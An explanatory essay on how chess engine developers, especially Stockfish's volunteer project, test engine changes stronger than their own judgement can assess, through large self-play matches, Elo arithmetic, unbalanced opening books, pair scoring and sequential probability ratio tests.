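# Improving systems their builders cannot judge: the case of chess engines

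## How chess engines outgrew their developers' judgement

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. Engines have played better than the best humans for about twenty years, and they are still improving. Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers write and test, gained more than 40 rating points with each of its two major releases of 2026.

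The people behind these gains play far worse chess than the program they work on. Suppose one of them edits a line of Stockfish's code, and in some position the engine now moves a knight where it used to move a rook. Neither the developer nor the world champion can tell by looking whether the knight move is better. The developers therefore decide whether to accept the edit by having the old and new versions play each other thousands of times and counting the results, without judging the move itself.

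### How an engine chooses a move

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman explained in *Interview With an American Medallist* (Shahade, 2008) that an engine does two jobs. It searches through millions of positions that could arise from the current one, and it evaluates the positions at the end of that search by giving each a number.

Suppose material is level and White's queen can capture a pawn that is guarded by another pawn. If a pawn counts as 1 and a queen as 9, an engine that looked one move ahead would score the capture at +1 for White. Looking one move further, it finds Black's recapture, and the score drops to −8. A quiet move elsewhere keeps the score at 0, so the engine plays that instead. The search assumes that each side will pick whatever is best for itself, and uses the scores of the last positions it reaches to choose the current move. Stockfish uses a version called alpha-beta search,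 which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice.

Search can handle the queen capture with little help from the evaluation. It is less useful when White has two quiet moves, one putting a knight on a strong central square and one tidying up the pawns, and neither leads to anything decisive within the depth the engine can search. The choice then depends on the evaluation. An engine that adds 0.3 of a pawn for the knight and 0.1 for the pawns will move the knight, and swapping the two numbers would make it move a pawn instead. For decades people had to supply these numbers, because the rules of chess do not specify them.

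### Certain results and uncertain moves

Ground truth means the correct answer or the real result, as opposed to anyone's estimate of it. In chess, the result of a game is ground truth. Checkmate is a win under the rules, so two strong players who disagree about the quality of the moves will still agree on who won.

A single move is harder to judge. Going over one of his own games for Shahade, Kaufman called the queen move he had played "much worse" than moving the queen to a different square. He may well be right, but this is an estimate. A correct answer exists in principle, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, and a move is a mistake if it turns a better result into a worse one. Computers have worked out these results, stored in tables called tablebases, only for positions with very few pieces left. In all other positions, a verdict on a move depends on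 a person's judgement or another engine's search.

Outcome-based evaluation judges a system by its results, not by how it obtained them. A developer who accepts the knight move because the new version won more games does not need to judge the move itself. However, a single result provides very little information. Each side makes dozens of decisions in a game, and the final score does not show which of them mattered. A better version also loses many games to a worse one. The developer therefore needs many games, and the number depends on the size of the improvement.

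### Measuring small gains

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. A win counts 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If one player stands d Elo points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 0 this gives one half. With d = 400 the power of ten is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 90.9%. With d = 100 it is 0.562, so E = 1/1.562, or 64.0%. These are shares of the points, not chances of winning. A player can score 64% over a hundred games with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 28 wins and 72 draws.

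With d = 1, a respectable improvement for one edit to a strong engine, the power of ten is 0.99426 and E is 50.14%. The better version gains an extra half-point, such as a draw instead of a loss, about once every 350 games, which is too rare for even the strongest player to notice by watching.

Developers usually run the formula backwards, from a score S in a match to an Elo difference:

d = 400 × log10(S / (1 − S))

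The answer describes those two players under the conditions of that match, and ratings from different lists do not share a common zero.

### Tuning by experts and by test positions

Early developers had good reason to trust human judgement, because the best humans were still better than the machines. In 1988 the team behind Deep Thought, the predecessor of IBM's Deep Blue, wrote a program that adjusted the numbers in the machine's evaluation to fit some 868 grandmaster games, according to the notes that accompany the surviving code, *DT eval tune*. For Deep Blue, the team brought grandmasters into the laboratory. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes an evaluation that recognised roughly 8,000 patterns on the board, with values that the team set mostly by hand. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,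 by 3½ to 2½. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the start of superhuman computer chess to that match.

Developers also needed to know whether a change had helped. Many used test positions with known best moves and gave the program a mark for each one it found. Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published a set of 24 in 1982. As Benn and Kopec point out in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, it remained the only systematic published test of chess programs for a decade. Lang and Smith (1993), in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs*, produced a much larger set by scanning about 5,500 positions from chess books.

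Lang and Smith acknowledged that this method had a limit. They guessed that 2 to 3% of their questions were faulty, but argued that this would hardly matter as long as no program could score 80%, because nearly all the wrong answers would then be the program's fault. Above that score, the argument weakens. On an older set of 300 positions from a book by Fred Reinfeld, Deep Thought had already solved 297 of a possible 299. Years of running programs on that set had revealed one wrong answer in the key and 24 positions with a second solution, so programs were already helping to correct the test. Another author's test converted scores into ratings that were usually accurate to within about 80 points, but it rated Deep Thought 379 points too low.

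Some developers tested programs on whole grandmaster games and scored them by how often they played the grandmaster's move. Lang and Smith objected that such a test cannot measure a player stronger than the grandmasters. A move better than the grandmaster's scores the same as a blunder. Any answer key written by people has this problem, and by the mid-2000s it applied to chess in general. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes superhuman play as "definitively achieved by 2005". By July 2007, Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, thought it "pretty clear" that all the top engines were better than the best humans (*Interview with Rybka designer IM Vasik Rajlich*, Chess Daily News).

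Progress did not slow when engines outgrew their developers' judgement, as developers had found another way to guide their work. AI Impacts plotted the rating of the best program on a Swedish list for each year from 1984 to 2018 and found a fairly steady rise, with one notable jump in 2008 that came partly from faster hardware.

### Counting fast games

Rybka shows the change most clearly because Kaufman, who was in charge of its evaluation, was a very strong player. He won the World Senior Championship in 2008, and the grandmaster title with it. He assigned numbers to the terms of the evaluation, such as the penalty for an isolated pawn, and added new terms where he saw a gap. He told Shahade that strategy books didn't help him set the numbers, because their principles conflict in an ordinary game and the books give no relative weights. So he tested each proposed change by having a version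 of Rybka with the change play one without it.

Most of the principles apply only once in a few hundred games, so a typical test ran to 100,000 games. Kaufman kept each game to about one second, which let him finish a full test in just over a day. Some results contradicted what chess players learn. Textbooks treat pawn islands (separate groups of pawns) as a standard weakness, but their weight in the tests came out tiny. Knights on very good squares were worth far more than Kaufman would have guessed. He still supplied the ideas, but his opinion as a grandmaster no longer determined which ones stayed in the program.

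Robert Hyatt, the author of the engine Crafty, had a university cluster of 128 machines that could play 256 games at once. He used it to run Crafty against five other engines from a fixed set of 40 starting positions. In August 2008, in the forum thread *more on engine testing*, he reported that two runs of 25,000 games each, with the same version of Crafty under the same conditions, had given ratings 21 Elo points apart, although the rating program put the error of each run at 4 points. Hyatt argued that if identical programs could differ by that much, most developers, who played far fewer games, were accepting and rejecting changes based on random noise. He also disputed a claim from the Rybka side that 80,000 games could measure a difference of one Elo point.

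H. G. Muller, another engine author, replied that chance alone would almost never produce the gap in 50,000 independent games, so the games could not have been independent and some common cause was distorting their results. Muller seems to have been right. In a later thread, *YATT.... (Yet Another Testing Thread)*, Hyatt reported that the disagreement had not recurred in four even larger tests, and that he had changed only the starting positions and their number.

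Hyatt had the better case on the 80,000 games, and Muller's own figures support him. Muller put the typical spread of a single game's score at 40 percentage points. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so over 80,000 games it is 40 divided by the square root of 80,000, or 0.14 percentage points. A gain of one rating point raises the average score by the same amount, so a version that really was one point better would come out behind in about one such match in six. Reducing the error to half the effect takes about 300,000 games.

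Few people could play that many games. Michael Sherwin, a participant in the thread, had only one computer to test on and wondered whether he should "just give up and quit".

### Fishtest and the neural network

Stockfish's developers test changes to the engine through Fishtest, a system that plays the test games on volunteers' computers. Gary Linscott announced a trial version in March 2013, in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, and at first had up to six machines. A developer submits a patch, meaning one proposed change to the engine's code, parameters or neural network. Volunteers' computers download the current engine and the patched one, compile both, play a batch of games between them and send back the results. The Stockfish developer Marco Costalba explained in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework* (2013) that each machine first measures its own speed and adjusts the thinking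 time to match, so that slow and fast computers contribute comparable games. Fishtest could also stop a match early once the evidence was strong enough.

In the 2013 release notes for Stockfish 3, the team explained that the new version number was due to the testing framework and not to any gain in Elo. By May 2014, Fishtest had 744 people lending computers and 52 developers submitting ideas, and by April 2015 it had played more than 165 million games, according to figures collected in Chess for All Ages (2015). The same source reports that Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the first twelve months. Testing doesn't account for all of that gain, since the open system also attracted new developers with new ideas, but without testing the project would have had no good way to sort those ideas.

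At this stage people could still read the evaluation, because experts had written its terms, even though games had set the weights. In August 2020 the team added a second evaluation, a small neural network (NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network") that learned from millions of examples to score positions. The network had no term for pawn islands that a grandmaster could inspect and dispute. The team based the decision on matches, and Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports the results. In one match of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting draws as halves, it scored 37,825 points, or 63.04%, which the formula converts to 92.77 Elo, the figure the team published.

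The gap widened as the networks improved. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the expert-written evaluation from the code, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to a passage from Stockfish's documentation in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first release without the expert-written evaluation.

In the team's tests, Stockfish 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17. It won four times as many game pairs (two games from the same opening with colours swapped) as it lost. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, gained up to another 44 points and won over three times as many pairs as it lost. A 44-point lead means an expected score of 56.3%, which leaves the older version with 43.7% of the points, mostly from draws.

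Machines now also provide the scores used in training. The developers trained the Stockfish 19 network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela, a rival engine. People still choose what kinds of information the network receives, such as threatened pieces in version 18 and pairs of pawns in version 19, but they use game results to decide whether to keep each choice.

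## Setting up matches that can show a small gain

Before the first game, a tester has to choose the new version's opponent, the time limit for each side and the starting positions. These choices determine how many games it takes to detect a gain of one or two Elo points, and they influence which changes look like gains.

### Opponents

On Fishtest, a patched Stockfish plays the current Stockfish. Hyatt instead ran Crafty against five other engines. His method takes more games, though it sounds like the better test because people want an engine that beats everyone, not only its predecessor.

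Suppose a tester can run 40,000 games. If the new version plays the old one in all of them, the error in the average score is 0.2 percentage points, using Muller's figure for the spread of a single game. If both versions play a field of rivals instead, each gets 20,000 games and an error of 0.28 points. Subtracting one score from the other combines the two errors into 0.4 points. Reducing that to 0.2 takes four times as many games.

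The tester can avoid playing some of these games by reusing the old version's results for several patches, but only until one of those patches is added to the engine and changes the baseline. A leading engine also has few rivals near its strength. Against an engine 200 Elo points weaker, a one-point Elo gain raises the score by about a quarter less than it would against an equal opponent.

Two versions of the same engine share nearly all their code and therefore most of their blind spots, so matches between them, called self-play, can miss problems. If both versions misjudge the same kind of endgame, neither will exploit the other's mistakes. A patch can also win by exploiting a weakness that the old version has and other engines don't, and gains in self-play tend to shrink against other opponents. Stockfish's developers accept these risks because self-play needs far fewer games.

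### Time limits

Fishtest mostly uses two time limits. Each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in short games, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in long ones. A single processor core finishes four short games in about two minutes and four long ones in about twelve, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*. Fishtest therefore tests a patch in short games first and goes on to long ones only if the patch passes.

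A patch needs testing in both short and long games because its value depends on how long the engine has to think. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, puts a 1% speedup at about 2.1 Elo points in short games and 1.4 in long ones. Suppose a larger neural network evaluates positions better, which adds 5 points in both, but slows the engine by 3%. In short games the slowdown takes away 6.3 points, so the patch loses 1.3 overall. In long games it takes away 4.3, so the patch gains 0.7.

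A change can also help in short games and hurt in long ones. Engines save time by skipping moves that look bad at a glance. In a short game, skipping more of them may help, because the engine can then search the main lines more deeply. With a minute on the clock, it would have searched those lines deeply anyway, and skipping more moves sometimes makes it miss a good one. For patches that should do better with more time, Stockfish's contributor guidelines also allow tests at 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move, or at the long limit with eight processor threads.

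Mistakes can still get through two stages of testing. In May 2026 the Stockfish project undid a change after someone noticed that the two test results in its description came from different versions of the code. The version added to Stockfish had passed a long test for doing no harm, but not the short one. The developer who removed it added that a change of that kind should have had to show a gain (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641*, 2026).

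Testing a change in long games can take far more computing time than testing it in short ones. One small adjustment to the search passed in April 2025 after 62,496 short games and 400,470 long ones, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025). The patched version scored 50.13% in the long games. At three minutes a game, those games alone would have kept one core busy for more than two years.

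Even the long games are much faster than tournament chess, but this testing doesn't seem to have produced an engine that is good only at high speed. In the comparison of Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 in *Useful data*, version 14 needed about six times as much thinking time to match version 17 in short games, and about 16 times as much in long games.

### The draw problem

Engines that chose their own first moves would play many nearly identical games. Testers therefore start each game from an opening book, a file of positions that arise after the first few moves. For years they preferred balanced positions, in which neither side has much of an advantage, but the best engines now draw almost every game from them. Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* reports matches of 1,000 games between Stockfish 16 and a rival engine, Torch, with three minutes per side plus one second per move. From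 one balanced book, Stockfish won 64 games, lost 20 and drew 916.

Draws hide differences in strength. Stockfish's general FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better engine, but its score is 58.5%, which converts to a gap of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would convert to a gap of 391 points.

More thinking time makes the problem worse. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a private rating list that uses a balanced book, puts Stockfish 15.1 above Stockfish 12 by 162 points in games of 8 seconds plus 0.08. The gap falls to 108 points at 60 seconds plus 0.6, and to 81 at the list's longest limit, a little over two minutes.

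Correspondence chess is the extreme case, because players have days for each move and may consult engines. Before engines were strong enough to help, the best players won by wide margins. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The 32nd final of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) ended in October 2022 with 119 draws in 136 games. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*.

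The 33rd final took nearly three years and produced 126 draws and ten wins, all ten of them due to the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov. The ten opponents who were awarded those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. Tani (2025) called this outcome "perhaps paradoxical" in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. In the next year's report, Tani (2026) wrote that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all in draws. Some of these finalists presumably analyse better than others, but we can no longer tell which ones from the results.

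The share of draws depends on the gap in strength between the players, their general level, the colours and the opening, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A developer testing a one-point patch to a top engine can't do much about the strength of the players, but can choose the opening.

### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

Stefan Pohl, who tests engines in Berlin, builds opening books called Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO), which give one side a clear advantage from the start. For the 2024 edition, he took games from a large commercial database in which both players were rated at least 2200 and cut each one off after six or eight moves. He removed duplicates and positions missing either queen. An engine then spent ten seconds evaluating each remaining position, which took about 80 days in total. He sorted the positions into bands by the size of White's advantage, starting at 0.85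 to 0.94.

Stockfish's developers now scale evaluations so that 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning in long self-play games, rather than an advantage of one pawn. The engine Pohl used follows a similar convention, so his lowest band lies slightly below the border between a draw and a win for White. In these positions, slightly better play can turn a draw into a win or a loss into a draw.

White's advantage would skew the test if one engine had White more often, so the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. If White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1 and neither engine gains from the opening. An engine that wins with White and draws with Black wins the pair 1½–½. Michel Van den Bergh found that the two results in a pair are strongly correlated, and wondered in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* whether this was because of the openings or because the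 engines were closely related. Fishtest now counts the five possible scores of a pair instead of the three possible results of a game, which reduces the number of games it needs.

*Useful data* includes the pair scores of Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 in long games, with 35,840 pairs from each book:

| Stockfish 17's score in the pair | Unbalanced book | Balanced book |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,316 | 1,196 |
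| 1½ | 29,060 | 12,279 |
| 1 | 5,269 | 22,234 |
| ½ | 194 | 131 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Elo difference | 164 | 72 |

Pairs ended level 62% of the time with the balanced book and 15% of the time with the unbalanced one. The Elo difference more than doubled with the unbalanced book, although the engines and the time limit were the same, so an Elo figure for a strong engine means little unless the book is named. The developers also use a measure that depends less on the book. They divide pairs won by pairs lost, counting 2–0 results double, which gives 162 to 1 for the unbalanced book and 112 to 1 for the balanced one, or 221 and 205 on the logarithmic scale they use.

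Decisive games also make scores vary more, so a bigger Elo difference isn't necessarily easier to detect. Pohl's matches between Stockfish and Torch allow a rough check. With his mildest six-move book, Stockfish scored about 12 percentage points above half, and single games typically varied by 31 points. With the two balanced books, it scored 2.2 and 3.4 points above half, and single games varied by 14 or 15. Stockfish's lead was therefore larger relative to the variation with the six-move book. The number of games needed falls with the square of that ratio, so a tester would need roughly three to six times as many games with the balanced books to detect the same difference between the engines.

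Fishtest adopted one of Pohl's opening books in August 2021. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl (2021) expected the share of draws on Fishtest to fall from about 90% to about 50%. Stockfish later moved to a book ten times as large, taken entirely from games on the website Lichess.

Stockfish's FAQ recommends comparing two opening books by playing the current engine against itself for about 60,000 games, with 30% more time for one copy. The better book is the one that shows the time advantage more clearly relative to the noise. The developers advise against using an older version as the opponent, because every patch since then was accepted for doing well on the current book, so that book would look better than it is. Using this method, they found unbalanced books "definitely better" for testing engines.

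White's advantage can also be too large. If White always wins, every pair of games ends 1–1, and the match is as uninformative as one full of draws. Pohl recommends choosing a band that keeps draws between about 45% and 60%. In his eight-move sets, Stockfish's lead over Torch fell from 82 Elo points in the mildest band to 67 in a band where White started about 0.2 further ahead.

Some of Fishtest's own positions may be past that point. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess played two copies of Stockfish against each other from the first 500 positions of the book and let one copy search twice as many positions per move. That copy lost 122 of the 1,000 games. An engine that loses one game of a pair can at best draw the pair, so by PavelChess's count about a quarter of the openings failed to show which copy was stronger, even though its advantage was much larger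 than a good patch gives. Such openings waste games, though they don't favour either version, since each gets the winning side once. A maintainer replied that the team was tracking the problem and saw no urgent need for a new book.

The problem may grow as engines improve. In *UHO Draw Death?*, Kappe noticed that the top ten or so engines were increasingly splitting their pairs of games 1–1, and that some games in one online competition were practically over two or three moves after the opening.

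### Volunteers' machines

Fishtest adjusts the thinking time to compensate for differences in speed between machines, but machines also differ in other ways. Code that runs faster on one processor may run slower on another. When the developers compared Stockfish's neural network with the old expert-written evaluation, the measured gap depended on how many volunteers had processors with instructions that suit the network. A machine may also be faulty or badly configured.

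Fishtest's statistics assume that each of the five possible pair scores has the same probability on every machine, and Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes a chi-squared test for detecting machines that break this assumption. In the short test of the April 2025 patch, the new version lost 23.2% of the 31,248 pairs by ½ to 1½, drew 51.2% and won 24.4% by 1½ to ½, with a few 2–0 results either way. A machine that played 400 pairs should therefore have about 93 narrow losses, 205 level pairs and 98 narrow wins. If it instead reports 120, 200 and 75, with the remaining five pairs split as expected, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected counts for each score, divides by the expected count, and adds the results. The total is about 13.6, and chance alone would produce a total that large less than 1% of the time.

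With hundreds of machines in a test, a few will look this odd by chance. Fishtest shows each machine's deviation in green, yellow or red, and the developers worry only when the same machine stands out regularly. The check can't detect an error that affects all the machines alike, because it compares each machine with the average.

### Positions that seldom arise

Fishtest switched books in 2021. According to the proposal for the switch, the new book would somewhat favour patches that do well in "sharp" positions, and nobody could predict the effect of this different "evolutionary pressure". As a partial safeguard, the project continued for a while to use a balanced book for some of its regression tests, long matches against an older release that measure accumulated progress. The balanced-book tests ended on 29 June 2023, just as Stockfish 16 came out.

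The likely reason is that they had little left to show. In *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1*, Kaufman (2023) reported two matches of 1,000 games between those versions, played that same week. Stockfish 16 finished 45 Elo points ahead with a UHO book and 11.5 ahead with the balanced book that the regression tests had used. He expected the balanced-book lead to be much smaller with more processors or more time.

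Uri Blass, a regular on the same forum, thought dropping the balanced tests was a mistake. In the thread *Stockfish and Tactics* (2023), he argued that a patch could help in lopsided positions but do harm in normal chess, and that a project aiming to play chess better should test its engine at normal chess. Conor Anstey answered that the positions come from real human games, that balanced books no longer work for strong engines, and that he had yet to see evidence of harm. Blass then looked up the first two positions in the book. Both had occurred on Lichess, but neither was in the site's database of master games or among more than eight million games between players with an average rating of 2500. Two positions are a tiny sample, but strong players tend to avoid openings that leave them clearly worse.

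Blass suggested playing against weaker engines from normal openings instead. That would produce decisive games, but it has the same drawback as testing against a field of engines.

There is decent evidence that progress on one kind of opening carries over to the other. Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 overwhelmingly from both books, and Kaufman wrote in *The trouble with UHO* (2022) that the engine that wins from UHO openings usually wins from balanced ones too. He thought search changes would probably help in both, while a new network could favour the kind of position it had trained on. In *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, a Stockfish maintainer called the switch a success but mentioned one case in which the two books gave quite different results.

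This evidence concerns whole releases and large gaps, so it can't rule out that some individual patches gain an Elo point or two from unbalanced positions and lose a little from ordinary ones. If such a patch lost 0.3 Elo points in normal chess, and single games varied as much as they did in Pohl's balanced matches, it would take about 440,000 games from balanced openings to reduce the error to half the size of the loss.

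## Deciding when enough games have been played

The simplest plan is to fix the length of a match in advance and read the score at the end. This wastes a lot of games. A patch with a bad bug may lose so heavily that a few hundred games expose it, and the volunteers' computers would still have to play the remaining 300,000. Testers therefore want to stop early, but the obvious ways of doing so lead them to accept worthless patches.

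### Stopping when the score looks good

If the new version is exactly as strong as the old one, each decisive game is equally likely to raise or lower its lead (wins minus losses) by one, like a coin toss. After 10,000 decisive games, only about 5% of matches end with a lead of 164 or more. A tester who plays all 10,000 games and accepts any patch with at least that lead will therefore accept about one in twenty of the patches that make no difference to strength.

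Now suppose the tester watches the score and stops as soon as the lead reaches 164. This doubles the error rate. The two versions are equally strong, so a match that reached 164 and continued would be as likely to finish below that lead as above it. For every match that would have finished above 164, the tester now also accepts one that would have fallen back. If the tester allows up to 40,000 games, the error rate rises to 41%, and with up to a million games it rises to 87%.

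In *Engine Testing*, Pascutto correctly suspected that playing until one side is a set number of wins ahead gives "zero confidence", because such a lead always turns up eventually. *Simple Sequential A/B Testing* describes the same problem using a gambler who bets on a fair coin against an opponent with unlimited money and always goes broke in the end.

Checking for statistical significance after every batch of games has the same flaw. The lead needed for significance grows with the square root of the number of games, but if the tester keeps checking, one of two equal versions will eventually reach it by chance.

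### Wald's test

The US Navy faced a similar problem when it tested weapons during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Captain G. S. Schuyler doubted the test the Navy had told him to use, which fixed the sample size in advance. He told the statisticians Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis that there ought to be something better. Abraham Wald found a better test, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), and published it in 1945. Lorden, who worked on such methods at Caltech, explained that they use larger samples when the data are inconclusive and smaller ones "when early results are dramatic".

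The tester first states two hypotheses. In the example without draws, the lower one could be that the new version wins 50% of games, and the upper one that it wins 51%. After each game, the tester divides the probability of the result under the upper hypothesis by its probability under the lower. This ratio is 0.51/0.50, or 1.02, for a win and 0.49/0.50, or 0.98, for a loss. Multiplying the ratios of all the games gives how many times more probable the match's results were under the upper hypothesis than under the lower. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying, so testers keep a running total of the ratios' logarithms, called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). Here each win adds 0.0198 to the LLR and each loss subtracts 0.0202.

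The patch passes if the LLR reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. This means the new version passes once its lead reaches 147 wins plus one for every 100 games played. The failing line starts at −147 and rises at the same rate. If the versions are equal, the lead stays around zero and the failing line reaches it after about 14,700 games. If the new version's true win rate is 51%, its lead grows by an average of two wins per 100 games and reaches the passing line in about the same time. The tester can check the result after every game without raising the error rate because the passing line keeps moving away from an equal version.

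The limits follow from the error rates the tester is willing to accept. Take any sequence of results that ends in a pass, and suppose that passing requires a likelihood ratio of at least A. The sequence is then at least A times as probable under the upper hypothesis as under the lower one. This holds for every passing sequence, so it also holds for their total:

P(pass if the upper hypothesis is true) ≥ A × P(pass if the lower hypothesis is true)

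If the tester wants the first probability to be 95% and the second 5%, A must be 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the upper limit is the natural logarithm of 19, which is 2.944. The same argument for failing sequences gives a ratio of 0.05/0.95 and a limit of −2.944. A single game barely moves the LLR, so the match stops almost exactly on the limit and the inequality is close to an equality. Even without that approximation, a patch at the lower hypothesis has at most a 1 in 19 chance of passing, however long the test runs, because no probability can exceed 1.

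The two error rates can differ. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine authors, shows a test with limits of −2.25 and 2.89, which correspond to 5% false passes and 10% false failures.

### What the error rates promise

The 5% error rate applies to patches whose true gain equals one of the two hypotheses. A patch below the lower hypothesis passes less often than that, and one above the upper hypothesis fails less often. The 5% limit does not cover patches in between, and one halfway between the hypotheses has an even chance of passing.

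The chance that a passing patch is good also depends on how many of the submitted patches are good, so a pass doesn't mean that the chance is 95%. This matters to a project that tests thousands of patches.

The test chooses between two hypotheses but measures the size of a gain poorly. The guide's example ended after 4,186 games with an estimated gain of 13.9 Elo points and a margin of error of 7.6. That was enough to choose between gains of 0 and 5 points, but the true gain could easily be 7 or 20. In *sprt and margin of error* (October 2013), Kaufman tried Stockfish's settings on the large difference between his engine Komodo searching eight half-moves ahead and the same engine searching seven. Linscott replied that the settings were meant for small improvements, and that someone expecting 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones. Estimates from tests that pass also tend to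 be too high, because a lucky run helps a patch pass.

The tester must choose the hypotheses before seeing the games. *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*, a forum thread from 2013, works through a Stockfish test with 8,174 wins, 7,956 losses and 23,688 draws. The wins added 224.7 to the LLR, the losses subtracted 219.5 and the draws subtracted another 2.3, for a total of 2.95, so the patch passed. The hypotheses were −1.5 and 4.5 on a scale the project then used. Draws counted slightly against the patch because the midpoint of these hypotheses was above zero, so an even result was evidence for the lower one. With hypotheses of 0 and 6 instead, the same games give an LLR of −0.11, and the test would have continued.

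The guarantee on error rates also depends on the results being independent and the odds staying the same throughout the match. An SPRT on games like Hyatt's, which were apparently not independent, would reach one of its limits as usual, and the LLR would not show that the error rates were wrong.

Finally, the tester has to follow the rule. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells developers never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug very early. Retesting a failed patch gives it another chance to pass by luck, so the project generally limits developers to four or five tries at one idea.

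### One test in full

Pollock, in *Ptnml(0-2)*, asked other forum members to explain the record of a long Stockfish test that had passed. It gives two hypotheses, 0.5 and 2.5, and an LLR of 2.94. The new version had won 49,933 games, lost 49,344 and drawn 85,387, which makes 184,664 games in all. The record also counts the results of the 92,332 game pairs:

| New version's score in the pair | Pairs |
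|---|---|
| 0 | 111 |
| ½ | 17,977 |
| 1 | 55,561 |
| 1½ | 18,578 |
| 2 | 105 |

In 184,664 games, the new version won 589 more than it lost. Each extra win is worth half a point above an even score, so its average score was 0.5 + 589/(2 × 184,664), or 0.501595. The usual formula converts this to a gain of 1.11 Elo points.

The tester next works out how much the scores vary by chance. If every game were independent, the tester could ignore the pairs and look at single games. A decisive game is half a point away from an even score, so its squared deviation is 0.25. Of the 184,664 games, 99,277 were decisive, so the variance of a single game is 0.25 × 99,277/184,664, or 0.1344. The average of two independent games would have half that variance, 0.0672.

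The actual pairs vary much less. In the 216 pairs that ended 2–0 either way, the average score per game was half a point from even, and in the 36,555 that ended 1½–½ it was a quarter of a point from even. Level pairs add nothing to the variance, so the variance of a pair's average is (216 × 0.25 + 36,555 × 0.0625)/92,332, or 0.0253. That is smaller than 0.0672 by a factor of about 2.65, and the number of games needed for a given precision falls by the same factor.

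The saving comes from level pairs in which each version won once. The new version's 2–0 pairs, with two wins each, and its 1½–½ pairs, with one, account for 18,788 of its wins, so the other 31,145 must come from these level pairs. Since the versions swap colours, the same colour won both games of each such pair. These pairs contain 63% of all the decisive games in the match. Their results come from the opening and cancel exactly within the pair, but a tester counting single games would treat them as large random swings.

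Fishtest therefore uses the pentanomial model, named after the five possible scores of a pair. Stockfish also uses the gap between the two variances to estimate how unbalanced the opening book is. In this test, the gap corresponds to openings in which the favoured side scores about 79%, as if it were 230 Elo points stronger.

Pairing helped far less before Fishtest switched to unbalanced openings. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0633* (2020) records a short test from August 2020 in which 73% of games were draws. For that test, the same calculation gives a saving of only about 9%.

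### From pair counts to the LLR

Calculating an LLR requires the probability of each result under each hypothesis. In the example without draws, the hypothesis that the new version wins 51% of games gave the probabilities of both results. With five possible scores, a hypothesis about the gain does not determine the probability of each score. For example, a version could score slightly above 50% with many level pairs or with few.

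Fishtest handles this with the generalized SPRT. For each hypothesis, it finds the five probabilities that make the observed pair counts most likely while still giving the stated gain. It then compares how likely the counts are under the two sets of probabilities. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a 2014 paper by Xiaoou Li, Jingchen Liu and Zhiliang Ying on the method, and Michel Van den Bergh's 2017 *A Practical Introduction to the GSPRT*.

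The generalized test has a weaker mathematical guarantee than Wald's. Stockfish's developers say it behaves like the ordinary SPRT as the error rates approach zero, but an error rate of 5% is not especially close to zero. They have checked many of their formulas by simulation. Because the tests are so long, the error from estimating the five probabilities should also be tiny by the end.

The hypotheses 0.5 and 2.5 are in normalized Elo, a scale that Van den Bergh introduced to express a gain relative to the noise. If S is the average score and σ the standard deviation of a single game's score, then

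normalized Elo = 347.4 × (S − 0.5) / σ

The tester calculates σ as the square root of twice the pair variance. In Pollock's example, σ is √(2 × 0.0253), or 0.225, so the normalized gain is 347.4 × 0.001595/0.225, or about 2.46.

The constant 347.4 makes the two scales agree for small gains when there are no draws and the openings are balanced. Every result is then half a point from an even score, so σ is 0.5. If 90% of games were draws and the openings were still balanced, σ would be about 0.16, and one ordinary Elo point would be worth 3.2 normalized points. A gain of one ordinary point would be easier to detect because the results would vary less. In Pollock's example, one ordinary point is worth 2.2 normalized points.

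When a test has many games, the average score follows a bell curve very closely, and the logarithm of the ratio between two bell curves of equal width is simple. With N games, hypotheses e0 and e1, and a measured normalized gain e,

LLR ≈ N × (e1 − e0) × (e − (e0 + e1)/2) / 347.4²

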